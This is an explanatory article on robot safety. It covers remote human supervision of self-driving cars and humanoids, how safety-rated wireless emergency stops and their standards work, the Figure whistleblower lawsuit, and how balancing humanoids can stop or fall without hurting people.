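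Waymo updated its driving software in November 2025 to fix the problem and announced a recall the following month. But most of the incidents happened after the update, and in November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. The software had trouble with school buses, and at least once the person backing it up also made a mistake about one. A human backup is less useful if the same scenes confuse both the software and the person.

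One remedy would be to require more evidence before the car acts on the answer that could cause harm. Waiting behind a bus delays the car by a minute, while passing it could kill a child, so the car could wait until two agents independently agreed that it was safe to go. If each agent wrongly approved one such case in 100 and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong once in 10,000. But two people looking at the same unclear video would often make the same mistake, so the benefit would be smaller.

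A sensor that gives the robot information independent of its cameras could be a better check on the supervisor's answers. Suppose a humanoid asks whether a mug is empty before turning it upside down in a dishwasher, and the supervisor, who can't see the tea inside, says yes. A robot relying only on its cameras would have no good reason to reject that answer, but one that could also weigh the mug with a wrist force sensor could refuse to turn it over.

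Companies could also publish how often their agents are wrong. Waymo measures its agents' correctness as well as their handling time, but its letter to the senator contains no error rate.

### Hazards a remote person can and cannot cover

Another Waymo incident shows a sensible division of work between a vehicle and a remote person. A car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent in Novi called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. A car at that speed covers about 23 metres in three seconds, so an agent who needed even that long to respond could not have helped with the braking.

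The times measured in these studies suggest a rough division for humanoids. Its boundaries are a judgement and would shift with the robot's speed, the video quality and the number of people on duty.

| Time to harm | Example | What a remote person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | An arm swinging towards someone, a slipping mug, a falling robot | Nothing reliable; the robot has to prevent or limit the harm |
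| 2 to 10 seconds | A robot walking slowly towards a staircase | Stop it, if already watching and alert |
| 10 seconds to 2 minutes | Oil beginning to smoke on a hob | Help if someone is free and the robot raises the alarm early and explains the problem |
| Several minutes or more | Soup on a hob, a robot blocking a doorway | Usually deal with it, with time to ask a colleague or phone the household |

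Late detection can move a hazard into a class that needs a faster response. In the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, the car's software took six seconds to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, according to Mutzenich and colleagues. It didn't determine that emergency braking was necessary until 1.3 seconds before the collision. An alert person watching throughout might have had time to act, but one waiting for the software's alarm would have had almost none. The same could happen with a humanoid walking towards a staircase if its software didn't recognise the top step until the robot had reached it.

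Circumstances can also change the class. A robot blocking a doorway is normally a minor nuisance, but during a fire it can keep someone from getting out. The household therefore needs a way to move the robot by hand, without waiting for a remote supervisor to connect.

A supervisor who has only a few seconds to respond can't investigate and has to follow a simple rule, such as stopping the robot whenever in doubt. This rule is sensible for a robot rolling slowly across an empty floor, but for a humanoid in mid-step carrying a pan of hot soup, it is sensible only if the robot can stop without falling or spilling the soup.

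## How a safety-rated wireless emergency stop works

A safety-rated wireless emergency stop lets a robot move only while the robot keeps receiving valid heartbeats, which are short radio messages sent at fixed intervals by a transmitter in the stop button. If the person wearing the button presses it, walks out of range or lets the battery run down, the heartbeats stop arriving and the robot stops. Engineers use this design because a radio link can't guarantee that a stop command will reach the robot. Walls, metal shelving, people's bodies and other transmitters can all block the signal just as someone presses the button.

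### Why silence means stop

The receiver on the robot has a watchdog, a timer that every valid heartbeat resets to zero. If the timer reaches its limit, the receiver stops the robot. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2017), the standard for wireless machine controls that engineers usually cite as IEC 62745, calls this a "passive stop". In an "active stop", the button transmits a stop message. Some products send the message and then stop transmitting, while others only stop transmitting. An active stop is quicker because the receiver doesn't wait for the watchdog, but only a passive stop works when the radio link fails.

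Suppose a warehouse worker presses a wearable stop button just as a steel rack blocks the signal, so the stop message never reaches the robot. The button sends 20 heartbeat messages a second, and the robot's watchdog allows four successive losses, so the robot begins to stop about 200 milliseconds after the last valid heartbeat. At 1 metre per second, it travels about 20 centimetres in that time.

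Watchdog timeouts vary a lot between products. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) describes portable factory control panels that must send a sign of life every 4 to 8 milliseconds, with timeouts typically below 30 milliseconds. For wireless controls in general, IEC 62745 bases the timeout on a risk assessment but recommends no more than half a second.

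### What one message contains

A heartbeat that arrives could still be wrong. For example, a network device might delay a message by a second, so that the robot receives permission to move after the worker has pressed the button. *Industrial communication networks* (IEC 61784-3, 2021) lists eight kinds of communication error, and each message carries extra data so that the receiver can detect them.

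| Error | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Interference turns "stop" into "run" | A checksum, which the receiver recalculates from the message |
| Repetition or wrong order | A router sends an old "run" message again | A sequence number that goes up by one each time |
| Delay | A "run" message waits in a queue | A time stamp |
| Loss | Nothing arrives | The watchdog |
| Insertion, wrong address or a stray message that looks valid | The robot picks up another robot's button | A code identifying the sender and the intended robot |

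The receiver treats a message that fails any check as if it had never arrived, so the watchdog keeps running.

No checksum catches every error, so the standards limit how many may go undetected. IEC 62745 gives a formula for undetected errors per hour, Λ = R × ν × b, where R is the chance that a message is wrong and still passes the check, ν is the number of safety messages per hour and b is the number of receivers. Λ has to stay below 1 percent of the dangerous failure rate specified for the function. For a function at the upper edge of SIL 3, that limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour. A button sending 20 messages a second to one robot sends 72,000 an hour, so R has to be below about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the same button controlled 1,000 robots, R would have to be 1,000 times lower.

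A common 32-bit checksum accepts a completely random message about once in 4.3 billion tries, or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would be too often on its own. But interference usually flips only a few bits in a short message, and a well-chosen checksum catches all errors of that size, so R can be far lower.

### The black channel

With these checks, engineers don't have to trust the link between the button and the receiver. They call this the black channel principle. They treat the radio, the routers and any cables in between as a single channel that might lose, delay or garble any message, and they put all the checks in the safety-rated devices at the two ends. *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (2022) explains that the channel then needs no safety validation. This suits radio well, because its quality keeps changing in ways nobody can know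 in detail. Without the principle, a warehouse might have to certify every wifi router and recertify it after each software update.

The black channel detects errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it can't keep the link working. If the radio is jammed, the robot stops. This design assumes that a stopped robot is safe, which may be false for a humanoid on a staircase.

The devices at each end of the wireless link must be safety-rated separately from the protocol. IEC 61784-3 warns that running a safety protocol on an ordinary device doesn't make it a safety device. An ordinary computer might check every message correctly for a year and then freeze with its output stuck on "run".

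### From the receiver to the motors

The usual protection against a stuck output is a receiver with two channels. Two processors check each message separately, and each holds a switch closed only while its checks allow the robot to move. The switches are in series, so the motors have power only while both are closed. If a processor freezes or a switch sticks in one channel, the other channel can still stop the robot. The receiver also tests itself, since an unnoticed fault would leave only one working channel.

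IEC 62745 requires that no single fault disable a safety-related stop, though it doesn't prescribe this exact design. Wherever reasonably practicable, the system should also detect the fault by the next time someone needs the stop. The minimum rating is SIL 1 or PL c.

The switches may disconnect the motors' power or trigger safe torque off, a function in the motor electronics that prevents the motors from producing any turning force. *ZeloS* (2025) describes a research vehicle with both a software watchdog and this kind of cut-off. The main computer and the drive modules monitor each other's messages, and each side can start a safe stop if the other stops sending them. A certified wireless stop can separately remove the drive torque. A humanoid needs the same separation, because otherwise a crash of the computer that runs the policy could disable the stop.

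### How often false stops happen

Because the robot stops when heartbeats stop arriving, a poor radio link can stop it even when nobody has pressed the button. Suppose a robot should receive 72,000 heartbeats an hour and stops after missing four in a row. If each heartbeat has an independent probability p of being lost, a false stop happens whenever four losses follow a heartbeat that got through, so the hourly rate of false stops is about 72,000 × (1 − p) × p⁴.

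With 1 percent loss, this gives about 0.0007 false stops per robot-hour. A single robot running nonstop would have one about every two months, but a fleet of 1,000 would have about 0.7 an hour. With 5 percent loss, the rate is about 0.4 per robot-hour, which would make the robot hard to use. The rate is about 600 times higher because the formula raises the loss rate to the fourth power.

In practice, losses often come in bursts, for example when someone walks between the robot and the transmitter, or when the robot switches from one wifi access point to another. If the average loss is still 1 percent, but each lost message has an even chance of being followed by another, the robot loses 720 messages an hour in about 360 runs, and one run in eight reaches four losses. That makes 45 false stops an hour, more than 60,000 times as many as with independent losses. A maker who measures only the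 average loss could therefore badly misjudge how often the robot will stop.

Waiting for ten losses, or half a second, makes false stops rarer:

| Message loss | False stops per robot-hour, stopping after 4 losses | False stops per robot-hour, stopping after 10 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, independent | 0.0007 | Practically none |
| 5%, independent | 0.4 | Practically none |
| 1%, in bursts as above | 45 | 0.7 |

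A longer timeout delays the stop when the stop message fails to arrive. With a timeout of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2, a robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 50 centimetres before it began to slow down, instead of 20. People also have to keep farther away. *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time* (2024) derived a minimum distance of 0.3 metres from moving parts for a test system with a wireless emergency stop and a light barrier, assuming that a hand moves at 2 metres per second. That implies a worst-case response time of about 0.15 seconds. At the same hand speed, a response time of half a second would require a distance of 1 metre.

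A very short watchdog timeout isn't necessarily safer, because workers who have to restart a robot several times a shift may look for a way to bypass the stop.

Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, measured how long safety messages took over different networks in an office with other wifi traffic. Messages over Wi-Fi 6 averaged about 5 milliseconds, but the slowest took 73 to 90. A private 5G network averaged 27 to 31 milliseconds, but its slowest messages took only 52 to 61. A watchdog set at 70 milliseconds would therefore have caused false stops on the wifi network and none on 5G. The 30-millisecond setting typical of factory control panels would have been too short for both.

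Beuster and colleagues conclude that 5G's predictable delays allow a shorter watchdog timeout. Their measurements suggest this, but they tested each setting with only 10,000 message cycles. If none of 10,000 messages exceeds a given delay, we can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 would. At 20 messages a second, about 22 messages an hour could still be late. Most homes have wifi and no private 5G network, so a maker of home robots would probably need a longer timeout or a direct radio link between the button and the robot.

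### What the standards require

Five standards cover different parts of a wireless stop. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets out how an emergency stop must behave on any machine. The other four deal with the machine's electrical system, the wireless control, the messages and the development process.

| Standard | Subject | Main requirements for a wireless stop |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13850 | Emergency stops on all machines | One human action starts it; it works at all times, overrides other functions and lasts until someone resets it |
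| IEC 60204-1 | Electrical equipment of machines | The stop cuts motor power at once or after a controlled stop (category 0 or 1); a wireless button can't be the only emergency stop |
| IEC 62745 | Wireless controls | Loss of signal stops the machine; no single fault disables the stop; at least SIL 1 or PL c |
| IEC 61784-3 | Safety messages on industrial networks | The devices detect the listed communication errors, and undetected errors stay within the limit for the claimed SIL |
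| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | The maker specifies, designs, tests and validates the system under a controlled process that matches its SIL |

ISO 13850 requires the stop to work "at all times." A battery-powered button can run out of charge, but it can meet this requirement with a passive stop, because the robot can't move while the button is unavailable. A dead button can still mislead someone who takes it from a drawer and presses it to stop a robot linked to another button. A light or display showing that the button is live reduces this risk, and IEC 62745 requires the control to indicate when it is transmitting.

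The rule against relying on a wireless button alone appears in a note to IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the draft second edition of IEC 62745. A humanoid would therefore also need a wired stop, most likely a button on its body. National committees finished voting on the draft in February 2026, and its European version is due in June 2027. A passage of ISO 13850 quoted by IDEC, a switch maker, suggests placing stop devices wherever the design expects people to interact with the machine. That might be a loading station in a factory, but people and the robot meet in every room of a home, which is a good argument for a wearable button.

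These standards treat stopping as the way to make a machine safe, though ISO 13850 does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk. That exemption does not justify leaving the button off a humanoid, but the maker must show that pressing it reduces the risk.

### FORT's wearable button and the warehouse door

In January 2026, FORT Robotics, a Philadelphia company that sells safety controls for robots and other mobile machines, launched the Wireless E-Stop Pro, a wearable stop button. It sends a certified stop command over long-range Bluetooth from up to 200 metres away, and a display shows the wearer whether the connection works. The robot needs a matching receiver, FORT's Endpoint Controller. An outside certifier rated the button at SIL 3 under IEC 61508. FORT has deployed about 12,000 units of its products since 2018, according to Automated Warehouse's *FORT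 Robotics releases Wireless E-Stop Pro for industrial environments*.

A robot with a SIL 3 stop button can still have only a SIL 2 stop, because the button, the receiver and the circuits that halt the motors all have to work, and their dangerous failure rates add up. If the button and receiver together fail dangerously 10⁻⁸ times an hour and the robot's stopping circuits 5 × 10⁻⁷ times, the total is 5.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is in the SIL 2 range. A better button would hardly lower that total.

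The 200-metre range is useful on a building site, where a worker may see a machine heading towards someone far away. It also lets the wearer stop a robot that is out of sight, without knowing what it is holding or who is next to it.

FORT's controllers can also send a stop without anyone pressing a button. FORT Robotics' *Wireless E-Stopping Improves Safety Around Warehouse Robots* describes a gated area where several wheeled robots worked. Each robot had its own stop button, but a worker entering the area would have had to approach every moving robot to press it. FORT put controllers on the door and on each robot. The controllers stay in constant contact, and every robot stops when someone opens the door.

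A door switch triggers this stop, so it is a protective stop, like the one at the edge of Digit's work zone, although FORT calls it an emergency stop. FORT designed the system to PL d and promises that it stops every robot "every time", but a PL d rating can't guarantee that. FORT said the customer had so far used it only in small test runs.

### Which robots stop and who restarts them

In ISO 13850, a stop button's "span of control" is the part of the machinery it affects. For a fleet, the maker has to decide whether a button stops one robot, all the robots in an area or every robot on the site. A frightened person shouldn't have to pick a robot from a menu, but stopping a whole warehouse because one robot dropped a tote is expensive, and other robots may be carrying loads that shouldn't be kept still. When robots work close together, stopping everything in the same room seems a reasonable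 compromise.

A lost heartbeat should normally stop only the robot that lost its link, so it needs a different rule from a pressed button. In a fleet of 1,000 robots with 1 percent independent message loss, one robot stops falsely about every 84 minutes. If each false stop also halted the rest of the fleet, all 1,000 robots would stop that often.

Someone also has to pair each button with the right robot. If a worker wears the button for robot 17 while standing next to robot 7, pressing it stops the wrong machine. IEC 62745 requires measures, such as address codes, to ensure that a command affects only the intended receiver. According to the standard, factory-set codes are more robust than codes that users can change, but they become awkward when workers move between robots. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024) presents a portable button that can move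 between automation cells, and the draft second edition of IEC 62745 has separate requirements for several buttons and several machines. As a simple check, the robot could flash its lights when someone puts on its button, and the wearer could test the stop before starting work.

When several people wear emergency stop buttons for the same robot, any of them should be able to stop it. Under IEC 62745, switching off one of several active emergency stop controls also triggers an automatic stop, so nobody can remove a colleague's protection unnoticed.

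Restarting needs more care than stopping because someone may be touching the robot. ISO 13850 requires the stop to last until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not start the robot. For wireless controls, IEC 62745 requires a deliberate reset at every control used to trigger the stop. If a resident and a remote supervisor both stopped a home robot, the supervisor couldn't clear the resident's stop from another city. This seems right, since the supervisor might not see the resident's hand caught behind the robot's arm.

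Whoever resets a wireless stop needs to see the whole danger area, just as someone restarting a fenced robot does. That may be impossible from 200 metres away, so IEC 62745 suggests considering an extra reset button fixed where the whole area is visible.

A link that reconnects automatically creates a similar risk. The operator may still be pushing the joystick forward when the link returns, and a robot that acted on the first message would lurch forward. The standard requires the receiver to wait for a neutral message, one that commands no hazardous movement, and the operator must then act deliberately to restart the robot.

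### Protecting the stop channel from intruders

The checks in a heartbeat protect against accidental errors but offer little protection against an attacker. A checksum reveals interference because the corrupted message no longer matches it, but an attacker can calculate a valid checksum for a forged message. IEC 61784-3 sets no security requirements of its own and refers engineers to other standards.

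The usual remedy is to add an authentication code, a short value that only a device with the right secret key can compute. The receiver rejects a message with the wrong code. An attacker could still record a genuine "run" message and send it again later, so the code must also cover the sequence number or time stamp. The draft second edition of IEC 62745 adds a cybersecurity section and grades protection against such replays and jamming.

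Beuster and colleagues tested how such protection affects network performance, using the security levels in prEN 50742, a draft European standard on protecting safety functions from tampering. Encryption and authentication added at most about 4 milliseconds to the average delay on any of their networks. Longer messages had a greater effect on the short-range radio link to the sensors, where each radio track could carry eight devices without safety data, four with it and two once authentication was added. A company with many wireless sensors and buttons may therefore need more radio equipment, but the added delay is too small to justify leaving the messages unprotected.

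No code can prevent jamming. If the system works as intended, a jammer can make the robot stop but can't keep it moving after someone presses the button. Such a stop is mainly an expensive nuisance for most factory machines, but it could injure someone if it makes a humanoid drop a pan or fall over.

An intruder might also attack the robot's main computer instead of the radio. Damion Shelton, co-founder of Agility, told a US Senate subcommittee that two recent security papers had identified a vulnerability that allowed remote takeover of a Chinese humanoid sold in the United States for less than $20,000 (Shelton, 2026, *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*). Agility competes with Chinese makers, so it has an interest in raising the issue, but any networked robot could have such a flaw. If an intruder controlled the main computer, a stop that runs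 as a program on it would be useless, but a separate receiver that acts directly on the motors would still work.

### Stop commands sent through an app

A red button in a phone app can look like a safety-rated stop but work in almost the opposite way, because the robot keeps moving unless the app's command arrives. The command may pass through the phone's operating system, the home's wifi, a company server and the robot's ordinary computer, and a failure in any of them can block it.

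| | Safety-rated wireless stop | Ordinary stop command in an app |
|---|---|---|
| If the link fails | The robot stops | The robot usually carries on |
| What the person does | Presses one button | May have to unlock a phone, open the app and tap |
| Worst-case delay before stopping begins | Known, set by the watchdog | Unknown |
| What carries out the command | A safety-rated receiver | Usually the robot's main software |

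A safety-rated stop could in principle work over the internet, because the black channel principle allows any kind of link, but delay makes this difficult. Safety protocols often need a reply to each message, which is why adding a safety protocol to Beuster and colleagues' 5G network raised its average delay from 15 to 27 milliseconds. At Waymo's usual delay of 150 milliseconds each way, a round trip would take 300 milliseconds, more than half of the recommended half-second limit, even if no messages were lost. Every internet outage would also stop the robot.

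A remote supervisor's stop button will therefore probably send an ordinary command, at least in homes. It is still useful when a robot is about to block a doorway or has left a pan on the hob. A maker could add a slower heartbeat between the supervisor's desk and the robot, so that after a few seconds without contact the robot puts down what it is holding and waits. That would help during long outages, but a resident standing next to the robot needs a faster stop that doesn't depend on the internet.

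Humanoid makers publish little about which kind of stop they offer. Agility provides the clearest information, but having an emergency stop button and PL d safety functions doesn't mean Digit has a safety-rated wireless button. An owner who ends a NEO session takes control away from the Expert, but 1X's public descriptions don't make clear how quickly the robot stops moving or whether its policy then takes over. There seems to be no published safety rating for a wireless stop on NEO, Tesla's Optimus or Figure's robots. The makers may be developing one, but a buyer shouldn't assume so.

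### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he accuses Figure of dismissing safety concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

The emergency stop is one of the points in dispute. The law firm DDG writes that Gruendel recommended in writing that Figure maintain a certified emergency stop, and that a few days before his dismissal on 2 September 2025 he warned about the end of its safety certification efforts. According to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the complaint, Gruendel alleges that Figure dropped or downgraded the emergency stop's certification, and that employees stood close to robots without reliable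 stop controls.

Ngo (2025) reported further allegations in *Engineer says he was fired after warning*. Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He also claims Figure had shown investors a product safety plan and then "gutted" it in the month the funding round closed.

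Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told reporters that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would refute the claims in court. As of early December 2026, there seemed to be no public report of a ruling or settlement, so the claims remain unproven.

Gruendel is seeking damages, and his complaint gives only one side. But a certification project normally leaves plans, test reports and correspondence with a certifier, so a court could check whether Figure canceled the project more easily than whether executives took safety seriously. Even if Figure did cancel it, the button might still work. Certification matters because it gives outsiders evidence that the stop will work when a processor freezes or a relay sticks, which a few successful presses in a demonstration can't provide.

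### A wireless stop for a Unitree humanoid

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) used existing certified parts to build a stop system for a humanoid, the Unitree G1. The robot moved small cubes between stations in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres, which had a light curtain across its open side and an emergency stop button. Both were connected to a safety-rated controller, which sent heartbeats and stop commands to the robot over industrial wifi. If someone crossed the light curtain or pressed the button, or if the radio link broke, the robot was meant to stand still until a person acknowledged the stop on a control panel.

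In a comparable Siemens system for ordinary machines, the emergency stop button and the controller together fail dangerously about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times an hour, or once in roughly 19,000 years of continuous running. On the G1, the heartbeats arrived at a program on the robot's Linux computer, which isn't safety-rated. That program sent the walking software a command to bring the robot to a balanced stop. Ding and colleagues could not give a failure rate for this last part, so they claimed no SIL or PL for the whole stop.

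The designers could have used a safety-rated receiver and a pair of power switches to cut the G1's power without relying on its computer, as on an ordinary machine. They left the switches out because a walking G1 would fall if it lost power.

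## What a stop does to a balancing or loaded robot

Cutting the power is a good way to stop an arm bolted to a factory floor, because the base can't tip and, on most such arms, springs clamp brakes onto the joints when the current stops. But a humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If they lose power, it may fold at the knees, topple or drop what it is holding. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that such a fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

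A robot with brakes on its joints could still fall when stopped. The brakes would lock the joints in position, but a robot held that way stays up only while its weight is over its feet, and in the middle of a step it often isn't.

### How fast a humanoid falls

The simplest model of a fall is an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a stiff rod that pivots at the ground. Its time constant is τ = √(L/g), where L is the height of the weight and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ground, τ is √(0.9/9.81), or 0.30 seconds. A robot that starts with a lean of θ₀ leans by about θ₀ cosh(t/τ) after t seconds, so once the fall is under way, the lean nearly triples every 0.30 seconds.

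| Time after losing power | Lean |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 5° |
| 0.3 s | 8° |
| 0.6 s | 18° |
| 0.95 s | 57° (one radian) |
| 1.1 s | On the floor |

Starting closer to upright gains little time. From a lean of 1 degree, the robot passes one radian (about 57 degrees) in about 1.4 seconds. If it was walking forward at 1 metre per second when it lost power, it goes from 5 degrees to one radian in about half a second. The model also assumes stiff legs. If the knees give way, the robot could come down faster, since an object in free fall drops 0.9 metres in 0.43 seconds. Friction in the gears would slow it, though.

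In the earlier example of the moving arm, an attentive remote supervisor needed 1.3 seconds to see the problem and get a command to the robot. This robot would already be on the floor by then, and someone standing beside it with a button would hardly do better. In either case, the robot has to control the last second itself, with its own sensors and motors.

A falling robot releases at most mgL of energy, its mass times gravity times the height of its centre of mass. This is about 265 joules for a 30 kg robot and 618 joules for a 70 kg one. In this model, both robots land at the same speed, about 4.2 metres per second at the centre of mass and more at the head, but the heavier one releases 2.3 times the energy. Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, weighs 129 kg, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). With its centre of mass at the same height, it would release about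 1,140 joules.

These are large amounts of energy for a human body to absorb. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) treats tissue as a spring, so a body part with stiffness k reaches a pain limit F after absorbing F²/2k. With commonly used values for a brief blow to the chest, 280 newtons and 25 newtons per millimetre, the limit is about 1.6 joules. A falling 30 kg robot would reach it by transferring 0.6 percent of its energy to the person. Injury takes more energy than pain does, but the fall has far more than 1.6 joules available.

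A load makes balance harder, and dropping it suddenly can be worse than holding it. Digit 5 can carry 22.7 kg. If it holds that much half a metre in front of its ankles, it has to keep its own centre of mass about 9 centimetres behind them. If the grippers then let go, the robot is left leaning backwards by more than 5 degrees, and its legs have to correct that at once.

### How Digit stops

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety. The engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if there were communication problems. Stopping when the signal is lost makes an ordinary machine safe, but it created a new hazard for Digit.

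They next put a safety controller inside the robot and gave Digit a category 1 stop. In outline, it works like this:

1. Someone presses the button on Digit's body or on a wireless pendant, or the robot loses communication.
2. Safety signals travel over EtherCAT, an industrial network that links the robot's parts. A protocol called FailSafe over EtherCAT protects them with checks like those in a wireless stop button's messages.
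3. The safety controller, a small industrial computer known as a safety PLC, starts the stop. It can do this even when the main control system has a software bug or has made a bad decision.
4. The motors keep their power until Digit can stop without falling over, as heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains.
5. The system cuts the power.

Step 4 is the weak point. When Agility Robotics announced these features in March 2025, it gave a PL d rating for the safety controller's functions but none for the balancing software. A safety controller can reliably order a stop and remove power, but between the two, much more complicated software has to keep the robot upright. If that software has crashed, Digit still falls when the power is cut. Agility judged that these measures were not enough to guarantee people's safety, and has kept every Digit at customers'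 sites behind barriers.

Digit 5 is meant to work without them. It stops or sits when its sensors detect someone too close, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). In *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, Tangermann (2026) describes it dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Kneeling lowers the robot under control and leaves it less far to fall. A person on site will also be able to stop it with a safety pendant from FORT, according to Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026).

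The person detection will run on an NVIDIA computer with a separate safety processor that has its own power supply and clock. NVIDIA's laboratory is inspecting Agility's design before an outside body certifies it. The separate processor protects against crashes and hardware faults, but the detection relies on AI, so Agility still has to show how often the system misses a worker half hidden behind a pallet. Customers can't test this yet. Agility plans early access for the first half of 2027 and general sales for the end of that year.

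### The order of fallbacks

A humanoid that is in trouble but still balanced has better options than cutting its power. A sensible approach is to try the gentlest option first and move to the next gentlest whenever something that option needs has failed.

| Fallback | What has to be working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Balance, leg motors, whatever detected the problem | Upright and still carrying the load |
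| Put down the load | Balance, arms, hands, a view of a clear surface | Upright with empty hands |
| Crouch, kneel or sit | Balance, leg motors, joint sensors, clear floor | Low, with little left to fall |
| Damp the joints | Motor electronics | A slowed collapse |
| Cut the power | A switch | A fall, unless the robot is already low |

Crouching from 0.9 to 0.4 metres reduces the energy of a 70 kg robot's fall from 618 to 275 joules. But a crouching robot still has to balance on its feet, and it tips faster than a standing one because its time constant is 0.20 seconds. The robot therefore needs to end in a posture it can hold without power, such as kneeling with its weight well within the area supported by its shins and feet.

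Damping makes each joint resist movement, like the closer on a heavy door. *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures*, from the Korean company Rainbow Robotics, describes damping on its four-legged robots. After someone presses the emergency stop button, the legs no longer accept commands, and the robot may settle to the ground under its own weight. Rainbow Robotics also tells users to allow up to about 1 metre for a safety stop on flat ground, and more on slopes. Damping suits these robots because the body is low and sits between four feet. On a humanoid, it slows the bending of the knees but can't stop the robot from tipping over the edge of its feet.

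The policy shouldn't control these fallbacks, since it may be what went wrong. Slowing down and kneeling could be fixed routines. Putting down a mug of tea is harder, because the robot has to find a clear patch of counter, and that usually takes the same cameras and learned vision as the policy. If those have failed, the robot could still stand and use its orientation sensors to keep the mug level long enough for a remote supervisor to choose a spot and guide the arm there.

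The order also has to change to suit the emergency. If the robot has pinned someone against a cupboard, it should release them before it finds a place to put down the plate it is carrying. Someone who presses the button because an arm is swinging towards them expects the arm to stop immediately, before the robot crouches. A maker could have the arms stop at once while the legs keep balancing, though the legs would then have to absorb the jolt.

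### Stopping upright and falling well

A person can press a stop button at any moment, even when the robot can no longer stop without falling. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines the "safe-stoppable envelope" as the states from which a fixed stopping routine still reliably works. Ding and Cui, two of the Siemens engineers who built the G1's stop system, also worked on the paper. The team trained a monitor to predict, while the robot is moving, whether the routine would bring it to a stable posture. A robot that always stayed inside the envelope could be stopped safely at any time, but it might have to walk more slowly and carry less.

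*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) covers robots that are already outside the envelope for a safe stop, for example in the middle of a jump or a sharp turn at speed. Forcing such a robot to stop upright can be worse than a controlled fall. The system combines a trained stopping policy with a module that estimates whether a stop is still possible. If the module consistently estimates over a short period that it isn't, the robot switches to damped joints.

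In simulation, a Unitree G1 stopped successfully from 96.4 percent of 179,650 starting states taken from motion-capture recordings, and failed from about 6,500. The module's predictions that a stop would work were 99.78 percent precise, but precision would be high anyway if most of the starting states were stoppable. Its false-positive rate of 3.89 percent is more useful, because it shows that the module rarely approved a stop that was bound to fail. These are good results for difficult movements, but the failure rates are still many orders of magnitude higher than those in a safety rating.

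When a fall is unavoidable, the robot can still adjust how it lands. *SafeFall* (2025) combines a small network that predicts unavoidable falls with a protective policy that stays inactive until the network predicts one. On a real full-size humanoid, it softened falls backwards, sideways and forwards off a step, as well as falls caused by a rope while the robot was running at 3 metres per second.

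The way people fall isn't necessarily the best way for a robot to fall. A person will sacrifice an arm to save their head, but a broken wrist also puts a robot out of service, as *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. In that project, a simulated humanoid tried many ways of falling and kept those that did the least damage. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) added soft protectors to the body. Ordinary trial-and-error training often failed to produce a stable way of falling, but a policy trained to imitate examples learned to turn so that the protectors hit the ground first. The robot had no structural damage after repeated trials.

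All this work mainly protects the robot. A policy rewarded for protecting the cameras in the robot's head might make it twist towards a child as readily as away from one, unless the designers also track where people are and penalise landing on them. Even then, a robot that is a second from the floor can't change where it lands by much. Soft covers are more promising because they cushion anyone underneath as well as the robot.

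### The standard in preparation

No published safety standard specifies how a balancing robot should stop. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the existing one for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial arms doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots doesn't cover factories.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It applies to industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. The definition doesn't depend on the number of legs, and it includes robots that balance on two wheels. A planned second part will cover how companies install such robots at a particular site.

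The draft was out for committee consultation in June 2026, with no public sign of progress since. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in January 2026 to adopt it as a European standard. Automation World reported in July 2025 that completion was expected within four years, so robot makers may have to wait until 2029. According to Tech Briefs (2025), the leaders of the US delegation come from Agility, Boston Dynamics and an automation trade association. They know the problem well, but two of the three work for companies that will have to meet the standard.

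The draft won't help much in homes, because it covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid that a remote worker walks around somebody's kitchen is outside its scope for both reasons.

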